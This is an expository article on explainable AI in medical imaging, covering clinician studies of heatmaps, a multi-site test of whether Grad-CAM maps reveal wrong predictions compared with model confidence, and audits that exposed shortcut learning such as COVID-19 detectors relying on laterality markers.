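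The more careful studies were less favourable. Ud Din and colleagues rate only eight of the 51 as having a low risk of bias, and one of them is Jin's. Another tested 28 clinicians on breast cancer cases and found that more detailed explanations, including maps of the tumour's location, lowered accuracy compared with the simplest version of the AI. A third put an AI system with Grad-CAM heatmaps into the routine work of 45 emergency physicians who were reading chest radiographs for COVID-19. The model was accurate, but they didn't change their diagnoses. A tool that nobody acts on can't mislead anyone, but it can't help anyone either. (A different study in real clinics, at three centres, did report a significant improvement in diagnosis.)

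The split is widest in the last row, which covers safety. Few studies tested it, and the only two positive results came from designs meant to counter over-reliance. In one of the negative studies, ten clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases where the researchers had deliberately made it wrong, whichever form of explanation they saw. That figure is worrying, but it doesn't show how often they would have followed the AI without an explanation.

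The review also describes an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions. It left this experiment out of its main results because people had designed the explanations by hand. Heatmaps, with or without numbers attached, did not reduce the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions. Hand-made heatmaps avoid the technical faults of Grad-CAM, so better software might not solve this problem.

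Clinicians may not look harder at an explanation when the AI's advice is unsafe. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* describes a simulated intensive care unit in which physicians examined a mannequin, reviewed the data of six patients with sepsis, and prescribed fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. They received AI advice that was sometimes unsafe. Ud Din and colleagues, who appear to cite the same experiment, report that physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe.

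What clinicians say about explanations is unreliable. In one study in the review, 27 ophthalmologists often thought they had understood an AI's output better than they had. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites 2021 work by Gaube and others in which clinicians expressed scepticism about AI advice but relied on it anyway.

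The review's counts also need some caution. It describes a study of 31 geneticists using a facial phenotyping tool as finding high satisfaction with the saliency maps. This appears to be the study by Sümer and colleagues, who report that participants viewed the AI's predictions positively but were sceptical of the explanations. The largest study in the review has 118 participants, so the review doesn't include the larger trial by Jabbour and colleagues.

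### Why the results differ

Three of these studies compared AI plus an explanation with AI alone and reported results separately for good and bad AI outputs. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the explanation added. For Jabbour and colleagues, the last two columns show results for the standard and biased models.

| Study | Share of wrong or biased outputs | Effect when the AI was right | Effect when the AI was wrong |
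|---|---|---|---|
| Senoner and colleagues | 5 of 50 | +9.7 | −6.9 |
| Sümer and colleagues | 6 of 18 | −4.4 | +0.8 |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 3 of 6 | +1.5 | +2.3 |

Only the 9.7-point gain is clearly larger than chance would produce. The figures in the last column differ even in the direction of the effect. These results provide no good evidence that heatmaps help clinicians when the AI is wrong, and only weak evidence that heatmaps make clinicians less accurate than they would be with the AI's answer alone.

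Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement in the other column. The radiologists had to decide whether a lung lesion was present, and a lesion has a location. If the map highlights a spot, the radiologist can look there again and decide whether it is a nodule or the end of a rib. If there is nothing definite at that spot, the AI's finding is easier to dismiss. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians had to say why a patient couldn't breathe. Pneumonia and heart failure can both make the same part of a lung hazy, so highlighting the haze does little to help a clinician choose between them. The geneticists had a similar difficulty, because a map that highlights the eyes doesn't show what about them suggests one syndrome rather than another.

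Kraft and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Prinster and others on AI-assisted reading of radiographs. Radiologists who got local explanations, which pointed to features of the image in front of them, were more accurate and more receptive to the AI's advice than those who got global explanations based on prototypes (typical examples). The radiologists were largely unaware of this influence. This doesn't show that either kind of explanation is better than none. Being more receptive helps only when the advice is right, and a clinician who doesn't notice the influence can't easily correct for it.

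Ud Din and colleagues found more consistent benefits from explanations that use examples, such as similar past cases or an altered image that would have changed the diagnosis. In their strongest study of this kind, altered images produced more trust and satisfaction than LIME or another saliency method. But the 118 participants were not experts, and measures like satisfaction have proved a poor guide to decisions.

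Less experienced clinicians seem to gain more from explanations. Kraft and colleagues report that in a 2023 study by Gaube and others, these clinicians benefited most, both in their performance and in their own opinion, while experienced experts got no significant benefit. That makes sense if an explanation mainly tells people where to look, since an expert already knows. But being readier to learn from the AI also hurts less experienced clinicians when it is wrong. In the study by Rainey and colleagues, students said the heatmap had changed their minds 23.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for qualified radiographers. When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points once they had seen both the heatmap and the AI's verdict, compared with 4.3 points for qualified radiographers. Experience can't be the whole explanation, though, because Senoner's radiologists averaged 13.5 years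 of experience and still gained from the heatmap.

The AI's error rate determines how much each effect counts. Senoner's AI was right about nine images in ten, so almost any change that made radiologists agree with it more would have raised their accuracy. If they kept responding to the AI in the same way, the heatmap would lower their overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than half the time. But this calculation treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, and it relies on a figure from five images. Kraft and colleagues mention a related finding by Bansal and others that explanations helped only when the AI was better than the people who used it.

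### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

One proposed remedy for over-reliance is cognitive forcing, which interrupts people as they make a decision to make them think instead of following a quick impression. Hatherley and colleagues suggest that software could make clinicians wait thirty seconds, or record their own judgement, before it shows the AI's recommendation and explanation. According to Kraft and colleagues, Buçinca and others found in 2021 that people often followed AI suggestions, even wrong ones, unless the interface included such a measure.

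A clinician's agreement with an AI is more informative if she records her own judgement first. Suppose that she is right about 80% of yes-or-no cases and the AI about 90%, and that their errors are independent. They agree in 74 cases out of 100 and are both right in 72 of those, so when they agree, they are right 97% of the time. This calculation holds only if she forms her view before she sees the AI's. If she has already taken a faint shadow for an opacity because of the red patch, her agreement adds much less.

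They disagree in the other 26 cases, of which the AI gets 18 right and the clinician 8. She makes 80 correct diagnoses if she always keeps her own answer and 90 if she always accepts the AI's. She can do better than the AI only by recognizing some of the 8 cases in which she is right. With cognitive forcing, she learns which 26 cases need more thought, but not who is right in any of them.

This may be why answering first hasn't solved the problem in the studies above. The geneticists recorded a diagnosis for every face before they saw the AI's output, and their accuracy still fell by more than 20 points when the output was wrong. Rainey's participants also answered first, and they too were less accurate when the AI was wrong. Neither study had a group that saw the AI's output from the start, so answering first may have prevented a larger loss.

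Kraft and colleagues varied when professionals used the AI. Eight professionals marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings, sometimes with the AI's help from the start and sometimes using it afterwards to check their own work. When they used it as a check, a transparent version improved their performance on individual arousals by a median of about 30% over a black-box version. The transparent version showed which signals had influenced the AI, but it also displayed the AI's confidence and its threshold for flagging an arousal, so the explanations may account for only part of the improvement. The researchers also scored the professionals against the clinical standard that the AI had learned from, which favors agreement with the AI.

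Ud Din and colleagues describe two other designs that make the clinician compare alternatives. A "judicial" protocol, which presents evidence for and against a diagnosis, improved accuracy among 10 clinicians and made their trust more appropriate. A "frictional" protocol, which shows similar past cases instead of a heatmap, raised the accuracy of 16 readers from 78.8% to 80.9%. These are the two positive safety results in the review, and they are promising, but 26 readers are too few to be conclusive.

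All of these measures take time. The sleep professionals worked more slowly when they used the AI as a check, and most preferred to have its help from the start. A hospital that bought the software to shorten its reporting queue would prefer that too.

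## Can a heatmap show that a particular prediction is wrong?

Software could check heatmaps without taking up a clinician's time, by measuring where the colour falls on each radiograph and warning the clinician when it falls in the wrong place. This would automate a check that people often cite in defence of heatmaps. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, says that a model that focuses on the wrong part of an image "should raise an immediate red flag", even when its answer is correct.

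That warning applies to the model as a whole. If a network responds to monitor wires, all its pneumonia scores have a poor basis, but many will still be right because patients on monitors are sicker. A clinician judging one patient's score needs a narrower rule, that the score is probably wrong if the heatmap highlights the wrong area.

The rule can work only if wrong outputs tend to have different maps from right ones. To be worth checking, the map must also reveal errors that the model's confidence score does not, because the software already gives that score with every output. Suppose that it flags 100 radiographs as pneumonia and 40 of the flags are wrong. Thirty of the flags have scattered maps, and 24 of those 30 are wrong, an error rate of 80% compared with 40% overall. The maps still add no warning if the same 30 flags have the lowest scores, because a clinician who distrusts low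 scores will catch the same 24 errors.

Researchers call the task of spotting wrong predictions failure detection, and the standard alternative to a heatmap is the model's confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) used the probability that a network assigns to its own answer to separate right answers from wrong ones. They warned that this probability is misleading when read by itself, but it can still rank answers from more to less doubtful. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found that it did best overall in a large comparison of methods. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) tested more elaborate confidence measures on six datasets and found that none consistently beat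 it.

### A test at three sites

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps could add to confidence when a model moves to a new hospital. They trained two networks, DenseNet-121 (a convolutional network) and ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer), on chest radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They then tested both on 25,554 other radiographs, of which 21,834 came from the NIH, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. For each radiograph, the networks classified each of twelve findings as present or absent, except at Stanford, where the labels covered only eight. Each network made 303,768 classifications in total.

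A network flagged a finding when its score passed a threshold that the team had set on NIH data. Many of the flags were wrong, including 64% of DenseNet's at the NIH, 47% at Stanford and 57% in Hanoi, so there were plenty of errors for a heatmap to reveal.

To compare hundreds of thousands of maps, the team needed a number for how well each one was placed. A separate program outlined the lungs and heart, and the team drew a slightly larger region around them to represent the chest. They then calculated the map's anatomical enrichment:

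$$E=\frac{\text{share of the map's attribution inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

The Grad-CAM map of the toy network had the values 1, 0, 0.25 and 0.25. If the chest filled the left half of that image, it would contain 1.25 of the total of 1.5, or 83% of the attribution in 50% of the area. Dividing 83% by 50% gives an enrichment of 1.67. A map with the same colour everywhere would score 1. Dividing by area is necessary because hospitals frame the chest differently, and a chest that fills more of the image would contain more of the attribution anyway.

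The team measured confidence by the margin, which is the distance between the network's score and the threshold. They judged both measures by their AUROC for failure detection, the probability that a randomly chosen right flag has a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one. If three right flags had enrichments of 1.8, 1.6 and 1.4, and two wrong ones had 1.7 and 1.5, the right flag would have the higher value in three of the six possible pairs. The AUROC would be 0.5, so enrichment would be no better than guessing.

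The results for flagged findings were as follows:

| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| DenseNet-121, confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| ViT-B/16, enrichment | 0.524 | 0.536 | 0.522 |
| ViT-B/16, confidence | 0.660 | 0.656 | 0.681 |

Enrichment performed close to chance except with DenseNet in Hanoi, where confidence still did better. Confidence was not a strong detector either, since an AUROC of 0.65 means it ranks a wrong flag above a right one about a third of the time.

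Obviously misplaced maps were too rare in DenseNet to be of much use. Fewer than 3% of its flags had an enrichment below 1, so a program that gave a warning only in those cases would have missed nearly all the errors. In ViT, between 21% and 51% of flags fell below 1, depending on the hospital and on whether the flags were right or wrong, so the program would have given warnings about many correct outputs. Grad-CAM doesn't suit ViT well, but LIME and SHAP did no better on it, with AUROCs between 0.470 and 0.544.

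A stricter rule would be to distrust the output unless the brightest point lies on the lesion. At Stanford, where radiologists had outlined the lesions, the brightest point fell inside the outline for 69% of the findings that DenseNet correctly flagged and 15% of those that ViT correctly flagged. A clinician following this rule would have distrusted 31% of DenseNet's correct flags and 85% of ViT's. The clinician would also need to know already where the lesion is.

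### Five hundred flags from Hanoi

Hanoi with DenseNet is the best case for heatmaps in this study, and it shows what the AUROCs mean in practice. DenseNet made 1,160 flags there, of which 656 were wrong. Chapagai and colleagues kept half of the flags, choosing either those with the highest enrichment or those with the highest confidence. Scaled to 500 retained flags, the results are:

| How the 500 flags were chosen | Wrong | Right |
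|---|---|---|
| At random | 283 | 217 |
| By heatmap | 252 | 248 |
| By confidence | 210 | 290 |

Choosing by heatmap removes 31 errors, compared with 73 when choosing by confidence. At the NIH, choosing by heatmap was slightly worse than not choosing, with about 324 wrong flags in 500 instead of 318.

Confidence isn't good enough to discard flags automatically. In Hanoi, the half of flags rejected for low confidence contained about 168 of the 504 correct flags, or a third. It would be safer to use confidence to decide which flags a radiologist should check first.

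### When the relation reverses

Adding enrichment to measures of confidence barely improved predictions of which flags were right. The team fitted a statistical model that predicted whether a flag was right from the margin and from how much the score changed when they mirrored the radiograph. They fitted it on half of the NIH test patients, with and without enrichment, and tested both versions on the other half and at the new hospitals. The largest gain from enrichment was 0.005, for ViT at Stanford. The confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either network at any of the three sites.

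For DenseNet in Hanoi, adding enrichment lowered the detector's AUROC from 0.669 to 0.646. At the NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the fitted model slightly raised the estimated chance of error when a map was concentrated. In Hanoi, flags with concentrated maps were more often right, so the model adjusted the estimate in the wrong direction. LIME and SHAP showed the same change between the two sites, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of Grad-CAM. When the team refitted the model with labels from Hanoi, enrichment received a positive weight, but the gain of 0.009 could have been due to chance.

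Much of the reversal probably comes from the mix of findings among the right and wrong flags. Suppose every map for an enlarged heart has an enrichment of 1.9 and every map for infiltration (a vague term for a hazy area in the lung) has 1.3. Within each finding, the map is then useless for spotting errors. But if a hospital has 100 flags of each kind, and 80 of the heart flags and 20 of the infiltration flags are right, enrichment will have an AUROC of 0.80 over all 200 flags, because the heart flags have higher enrichment and are more often right. At a hospital where 20 of the heart flags and 80 of the infiltration flags are right, the AUROC will be 0.20.

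The real figures fit this account. In Hanoi, DenseNet's median enrichment was 1.94 for an enlarged heart and 1.33 for infiltration. It flagged infiltration 195 times there, but only 58 radiographs had it, so at least 137 of the flags were wrong. Infiltration was a much more common label at the NIH, where 3,893 radiographs were positive and DenseNet flagged 4,263. When the team looked at one finding at a time, DenseNet's median AUROC for enrichment was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi. A radiologist who learned at one hospital that well-placed maps are a good sign might have learned mostly which diseases the software detects well there.

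### Why the map adds up to the score

For a network like DenseNet, there is a mathematical reason to doubt that the map is a second opinion on the score. The network averages each channel of its last feature maps over the $Z$ cells of the grid, multiplies each average by an output weight $w_k$, and adds a bias $b$:

$$y=b+\sum_k w_k\,\frac1Z\sum_i A_i^k$$

The full class activation map applies the same weights to each cell separately, so the value in cell $i$ is $M_i=\sum_k w_kA_i^k$. Adding up all the cells gives

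$$\sum_i M_i=\sum_k w_k\sum_i A_i^k=Z\,(y-b).$$

The order of adding makes no difference, so the sum of the map's cells, divided by the number of cells, must equal the score minus its bias. In the toy network, the map before division was 4, 0, 1 and 1. These add up to 6, and 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, which is the score because the bias is 0. The rule also holds for the version in which the bottom row counted against pneumonia, since 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 and 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. It would fail for the usual coloured overlay of that version, because Grad-CAM leaves out the negative cells.

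A high score therefore guarantees a large total on the map, so a large total can't confirm the score.

But the location of the values in the map can still be useful, even though the score depends only on their sum. If the 4 in the toy map moved from the top left corner to the top right, the total would still be 6 and the score would still be 1.5. If the top right corner lay outside the body, the map would reveal a problem that the score could not. Chapagai and colleagues found that, for flagged findings, the correlation between enrichment and confidence was never stronger than 0.15 in either direction. Enrichment did contain information that confidence didn't, but very little of it was about whether the flag was right.

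This is probably because a confident false alarm needs strong evidence, which for a chest disease usually comes from the chest. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, found something similar in another set of radiographs from the Hanoi collection, using Integrated Gradients. When their networks named the wrong disease, the maps still concentrated on real abnormalities more than chance would predict. If a network mistakes a tumour for pneumonia, for example, the map can still highlight the tumour. That gives a clinician good reason to examine the spot but no reason to believe the diagnosis.

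ViT doesn't end with averaging, so the identity doesn't apply to it. Since its maps were no better at revealing errors, the result can't depend on the identity alone.

### What one number can miss

Enrichment is a crude measure. It gives a full score to any map inside the chest, so it can't distinguish an opacity from a monitor wire that crosses the lung, or the correct lobe from the wrong one. A radiologist can make finer judgements, but Chapagai and colleagues ran no study with readers. Their result is therefore strong evidence against automatically checking whether the colour falls in the chest, but weaker evidence against having a specialist read each map closely. In the experiments with clinicians, though, there was no good evidence that heatmaps helped them when the AI was wrong. Chapagai and colleagues also suggest that other statistics, such as disagreement between explanation methods,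 might behave differently.

The NIH labels are another weakness because software extracted them from radiology reports. Some of the "wrong" flags were probably real findings that the labels missed, which would make any error detector look worse than it is. However, groups of radiologists labeled the Stanford and Hanoi sets, and enrichment was no better than guessing for either network at Stanford. The Stanford set is small, with only 480 flags from DenseNet.

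The negative result has an exception for findings that the networks missed. Such misses became a serious problem outside the NIH because the thresholds didn't transfer. At Stanford, DenseNet's sensitivity for oedema (fluid in the lungs) fell from 42% to under 1%, even though the network still ranked radiographs with oedema well above most others.

Among the findings that DenseNet didn't flag, the ones it had missed had more concentrated maps than the ones that were truly absent. The AUROC for enrichment was therefore below 0.5, at 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi, because higher enrichment pointed to a miss rather than a correct negative. The missed findings had evidence in the right place, but it wasn't quite strong enough to pass the threshold. When the team refitted the detector with local labels, adding enrichment raised the AUROC at Stanford by 0.030 for DenseNet and 0.052 for ViT,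 and in Hanoi by 0.024 for DenseNet.

This is a real gain, but it comes from an analysis the team added afterwards. The analysis also reverses the original rule, because the warning sign is now a well-placed map with a negative result. Clinicians would never see that warning in software that draws contours only above a cutoff. A hospital with enough labelled radiographs to refit the detector could instead use them to correct the thresholds, as Chapagai and colleagues recommend.

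### Studies with better results

Some studies have found that maps look different when the model is wrong. *XAI-Guided Analysis of Residual Networks for Interpretable Pneumonia Detection* (2025) used a version of Grad-CAM that also estimates how uncertain each part of the map is. On children's chest X-rays, 83% of false alarms had high uncertainty in critical regions, compared with 12% of correct detections. If the model flagged 100 X-rays and 60 of the flags were right, discarding those with uncertain maps would leave about 53 right and 7 wrong, far better than any result in the study of the three sites.

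This measure depends on how stable the map is, not on which part of the image it highlights. *VOICE* (2024) similarly applies two measures of a map's uncertainty to correct and incorrect predictions. But a model that is unsure of its answer is likely to produce an unstable score as well as an unstable map, and the 83% and 12% figures don't show whether the score alone would have revealed the same false alarms.

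Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, found that measuring a network's uncertainty could identify many of its errors without a heatmap. The study used two networks that classified brain MRI scans as showing one of three types of tumour or no tumour. Sharma ran each scan through a network 20 times, switching off random parts of the network each time, then averaged the results and measured how widely the probability was spread over the four answers. Setting aside the most uncertain 5% of scans raised accuracy on the rest from about 96% to 98%, which implies that this 5% contained around half of the errors. All the images came from one merged public collection, so the study can't show whether the uncertainty measure would work as well at a new hospital.

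A scattered heatmap doesn't always mean the model is unsure. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) used a method that gives several possible labels when the model is unsure. In 1,000 test images of organs, the maps were more concentrated when the model gave more than one label, so a clinician who trusted concentrated maps would have trusted the predictions the model was less sure of.

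The clearest case of explanations adding information beyond a model's own confidence comes from outside medicine. In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Ye and Durrett (2021) took a language model that answers questions about a passage and tested it on three new sources of questions. For each source, they trained a second program on 500 labelled examples to predict whether an answer was right. The program used the model's five highest probabilities and a description of the words in the text. Ye and Durrett then added LIME's attributions, summed by type of word, such as the total for proper nouns in the question.

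With the attributions, the program's accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.3% on passages that contained a decoy sentence with a false answer. On the other two sources it rose only from 71.2% to 72.0% and from 64.7% to 65.7%. The decoys probably explain the difference, since a model that gives a decoy's answer has to rely on different words. The explanations were most useful where the errors had a common cause that showed up in the attributions.

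Something similar might work on medical images if software first divided them into named structures. *ReLaX* (Wen, Sorenson and Ehrlich, 2021) did this with retinal scans, partly because in earlier work by Tsuji and others, the maps for wrong predictions had still highlighted the correct area. It split each Grad-CAM map among seven layers of the retina and suggested that a doctor review any scan whose split is unusual for the predicted disease. But the classifier made only two errors on 968 test scans, too few to show whether the idea works.

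### Health records

Cinà and colleagues argue, but don't test, that explanations are easier to judge when the features have names. If they are right, this kind of check should work better on health records.

To test whether heatmaps can reveal errors, a study has to include wrong predictions, which researchers often leave out. *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models* (2023) compared explanations of predictions from vital signs with the red-flag triggers that a hospital's own system had recorded, but only for correct predictions. Imaging studies do the same. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps of correctly classified chest radiographs and rated their plausibility at an average of 4.39 out of 5. Heatmaps of misclassified radiographs might have scored just as high, in which case the rating would not help clinicians find errors.

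Outside medicine, *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) found that seeing SHAP values did not significantly change how accurately people judged alerts. Apart from the data, participants relied mainly on the model's confidence score.

SHAP has found a different kind of error in hospital records. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) used it to divide a model's prediction error among the input features over three years of data from two hospitals. A plot of the results showed when a deliberate mislabelling of rooms began and revealed a real fault that had left the anaesthesia type blank for some procedures at one hospital. But the method needs the true outcome to calculate the prediction error, so it can't warn clinicians before they decide what to do.

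## Do explanations help developers and auditors find flawed models?

The need for true outcomes doesn't stop auditors from checking a model before it reaches patients, because they have many past cases with known diagnoses. An auditor may work for the developer, a hospital or a regulator, and needs to know whether the model's pneumonia scores have a sound basis in general, not whether one patient has pneumonia.

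Most critics of bedside explanations accept the use of explanations to find flawed models. Sau and Ng (2023), in *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare*, write that saliency maps are better at showing when a model focuses on the wrong thing than at explaining its answers.

### From a pattern to a test

When a red patch covers both an opacity and a monitor wire, one map can't show which of them the network used. An auditor can get around this because the two don't always occur together. Among a thousand radiographs, some will show a wire across a clear lung and others an opacity without a wire. If the network relies on the wire, the patches should follow the wires. But the maps may be unfaithful, so the auditor has to treat the pattern as a hypothesis and test it:

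1. Collect explanations for a large sample of cases, including some that the model got wrong.
2. Look for a pattern that makes no medical sense, such as colour that follows the wires.
3. Change the suspected feature and leave everything else alone, for instance by erasing the wire.
4. Measure how far the output moves, and compare this with the effect of equally large changes elsewhere in the image.
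5. Test the model on patients from other hospitals, where the feature may not go with the disease.

Developers and auditors have to check a large sample of images. Joseph Janizek, who worked on the COVID-19 audit described below, told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a system might appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only over many images.

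For the second step, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025) ask developers in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* to compare the features that contributed most to right and wrong outputs. For example, if a ward code contributes heavily to the false alarms but not to the correct ones, it deserves a closer look. In *The grammar of interactive explanatory model analysis*, Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2023) argue that any single explanation is easy to misread and that analysts should work through several kinds in sequence. Their user study on predictions of kidney injury suggested that this can make people's decisions more accurate. It can also make people more confident, which is helpful only if their accuracy improves too.

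### COVID-19 detectors that recognized the source of the image

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest radiographs with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed that these groups had taken their positive training images from one source and their negative images from another. A network could therefore classify every image correctly by recognizing its source, without learning anything about the disease.

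To find out whether networks did this, the team trained its own on a similar collection. This collection combined 112,120 radiographs without COVID-19 from the NIH Clinical Center with 408 radiographs of patients with COVID-19 from scientific articles and websites. The team also trained networks on a second collection that looked safer because all its images, 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive, came from the Valencia region of Spain.

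DeGrave and colleagues report that each set of networks had an average AUROC above 0.99 on new images from the collection it was trained on. When the team tested each set on the other collection, the averages were only 0.76 and 0.70. The networks had lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing, even those trained on the safer-looking collection.

This external test showed that the networks failed but not why. Simpler networks lost as much performance, so complexity did not seem to be the cause. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some "positive" patients might have had normal-looking lungs, but the gap remained when the team counted only patients whose radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

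The saliency maps suggested a more specific reason. The team used Expected Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients that uses many real images as baselines instead of a single blank one. Here the baselines were COVID-negative images from the training data. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted laterality markers, the letters that show which side of a radiograph is left or right. The style of these markers differed between the sources. Other maps highlighted the diaphragm, the edges of the image, or arrows drawn on published images. For one COVID-positive radiograph, the map was brightest in the bottom corners.

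The team then used a generative adversarial network (GAN) to look for differences without the saliency maps. One part of the GAN learned to redraw negative radiographs as positive, and another learned the reverse. Two further networks were trained to tell the redrawn images from real ones, which pushed the first two to make convincing images. The GAN was also trained to recover the original radiograph after redrawing it in one direction and then back, which discouraged unnecessary changes. It made the lungs hazier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also frequently added or removed laterality markers and altered the borders of the image.

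A GAN trained in this way shows how the two groups of images differ, but a classifier might not use all of those differences. DeGrave and colleagues therefore ran their classifiers on the redrawn images, and the predictions reliably changed. This confirmed that the GAN had altered features that affected the predictions, but it couldn't show which ones, because the GAN had changed the lungs and the markers together.

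So the team changed one feature at a time. They swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative radiograph, and in another negative radiograph they moved the shoulders up to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images. The networks' outputs were log odds $s$, which convert to a probability by $p=1/(1+e^{-s})$:

| Change | Probability of COVID-19 before | After |
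|---|---|---|
| Negative image receives the marker from a positive one | about 1 in a million | 50% |
| Positive image receives the marker from a negative one | over 99.99% | 98.8% |
| Shoulders move to the top corners of a negative image | about 1 in 76,000 | 0.8% |

Any alteration might disturb a network, so the team repeated each one with 1,000 random patches of the same size. If $r$ of $n$ random patches have a larger effect than the real change, the p-value is

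$$p=\frac{r+1}{n+1}.$$

On the positive image, none of the random patches lowered the score as much as the marker did (1/1,001). On the negative image, four random patches raised the score more than the marker did (about 5/1,001). The markers clearly affected the output, but these figures come from individual images and don't show how often a marker decided the answer. The positive image kept a very high score without its marker, so the network must have used other evidence, medical or not.

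External testing provided the decisive evidence that these networks were unfit for use in a new hospital. The team already had reason to suspect a shortcut because it knew where the images came from. The maps identified the markers and the shoulders as possible shortcuts, and the swaps confirmed that the networks used them. A developer needs that information to repair a model, but a hospital deciding whether to buy it could rely on the external test alone.

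Even if the networks had passed that test, the hospital couldn't have been sure they relied on signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in images from both new and familiar hospitals. If men are positive more often than women at both hospitals, a network that recognizes men will do better than chance at both. The team warns that external testing alone may miss such shortcuts, and concludes that explanations should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their evidence supports also requiring experiments like the swaps, because the saliency maps would have proved little without them.

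An auditor can also measure how much a model could gain from a shortcut without using an explanation method. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) combined radiographs from two hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia. A model that ranked each image only by its hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUROC of 0.861. A network trained on images from both systems had an AUROC of 0.931 on the same test set but only 0.815 at a third site. Knowing the hospital was therefore enough to get most of the network's apparent advantage over guessing.

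### A priest's visit and ink on the skin

Shortcuts in health records can be easier to recognize because the features have names. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes a model by Deasy and others that predicted which intensive care patients would die in hospital. The developers had given it many variables without selecting them first, and a closer look showed that a priest's visit was a strong predictor of imminent death.

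Reading the model's predictors exposed the flaw. The model would have done well on an ordinary accuracy test, since the priest's visits did predict death, presumably because someone had called him when the patient was already dying. It might also have done well at another hospital with similar customs. But Abgrall and colleagues point out that visiting patterns could change, and the predictions would then be wrong. The model may also be least useful when it looks most accurate, because staff who have seen the priest arrive already know the prognosis.

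Surgical ink is a comparable shortcut in skin images. Doctors often mark a suspicious mole before removing it, so a network can learn to associate ink with melanoma. In 2019, Winkler and others tested a melanoma classifier on benign moles with and without such marks, and it classified many more of the marked ones as melanoma. This comparison was enough to reveal the flaw without a heatmap.

### Radiographs without lungs

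An auditor who doesn't know which shortcut to look for can remove the part of the image that should matter and see whether the model still works. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this with 93,203 chest radiographs from PadChest, the Spanish collection that had supplied the COVID-negative images in the earlier audit. They trained networks to detect five findings, including pneumonia, pneumothorax and an enlarged heart. They trained some on whole images, some on images with the lungs blacked out, and some on images showing only the lungs. Because a cut-out along the edge of the lungs still shows their shape, the researchers also made versions that used a rectangular box instead.

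Networks trained and tested on radiographs with a black box over the lungs still detected pneumonia with an AUROC of at least 0.74. A simple model given only the patient's year of birth and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60, so those three facts can't account for all of the networks' performance. For all five findings, networks trained on whole images also did better on radiographs with the lungs hidden than on radiographs that showed only the lungs.

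Each experiment addresses a weakness in the other. Covering the lungs with a black box might disrupt a network trained on whole images, as black patches seem to have done in the breast MRI study. Training a network on images with the box avoids this problem, but that network's success shows only that the data contain clues outside the lungs.

Some of those clues could have been medical, because the heart lies between the lungs and fluid around a lung can extend beyond the mask. Sourget and colleagues therefore asked a radiology resident with five years' experience to read 75 of the images. In the images without lungs, the resident found only 2 of the 35 findings present, and one of those was an enlarged heart that was still visible.

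The team also tested the networks on NIH radiographs. Those trained with a box over the lungs had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.58, so most of what they had learned from outside the lungs in the Spanish images did not help on the NIH images. Networks trained on whole images had AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.72. Training only on the lungs did not solve the problem, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.60, although those networks had not been trained on whole images like the NIH ones.

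Masking provided the decisive evidence in this audit. The team also ran SHAP, which identified one shortcut that a doctor could name. A network had used a pacemaker, along with the heart itself, as evidence of an enlarged heart. When the lungs were missing, SHAP highlighted areas near the edges of the image for no apparent reason, so an auditor would have learned that something was wrong but not what to fix.

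Masking can miss a shortcut inside the region that should matter. Sourget and colleagues repeated their experiment with 1,345 photographs of the retina, some from patients with glaucoma. Doctors diagnose the disease partly from the proportions of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks given only the disc had an AUROC of 0.78, while those given everything except the disc had 0.58, or 0.44 when a box also hid the disc's shape. The networks therefore appear sound, but they could still be using a shortcut inside the disc.

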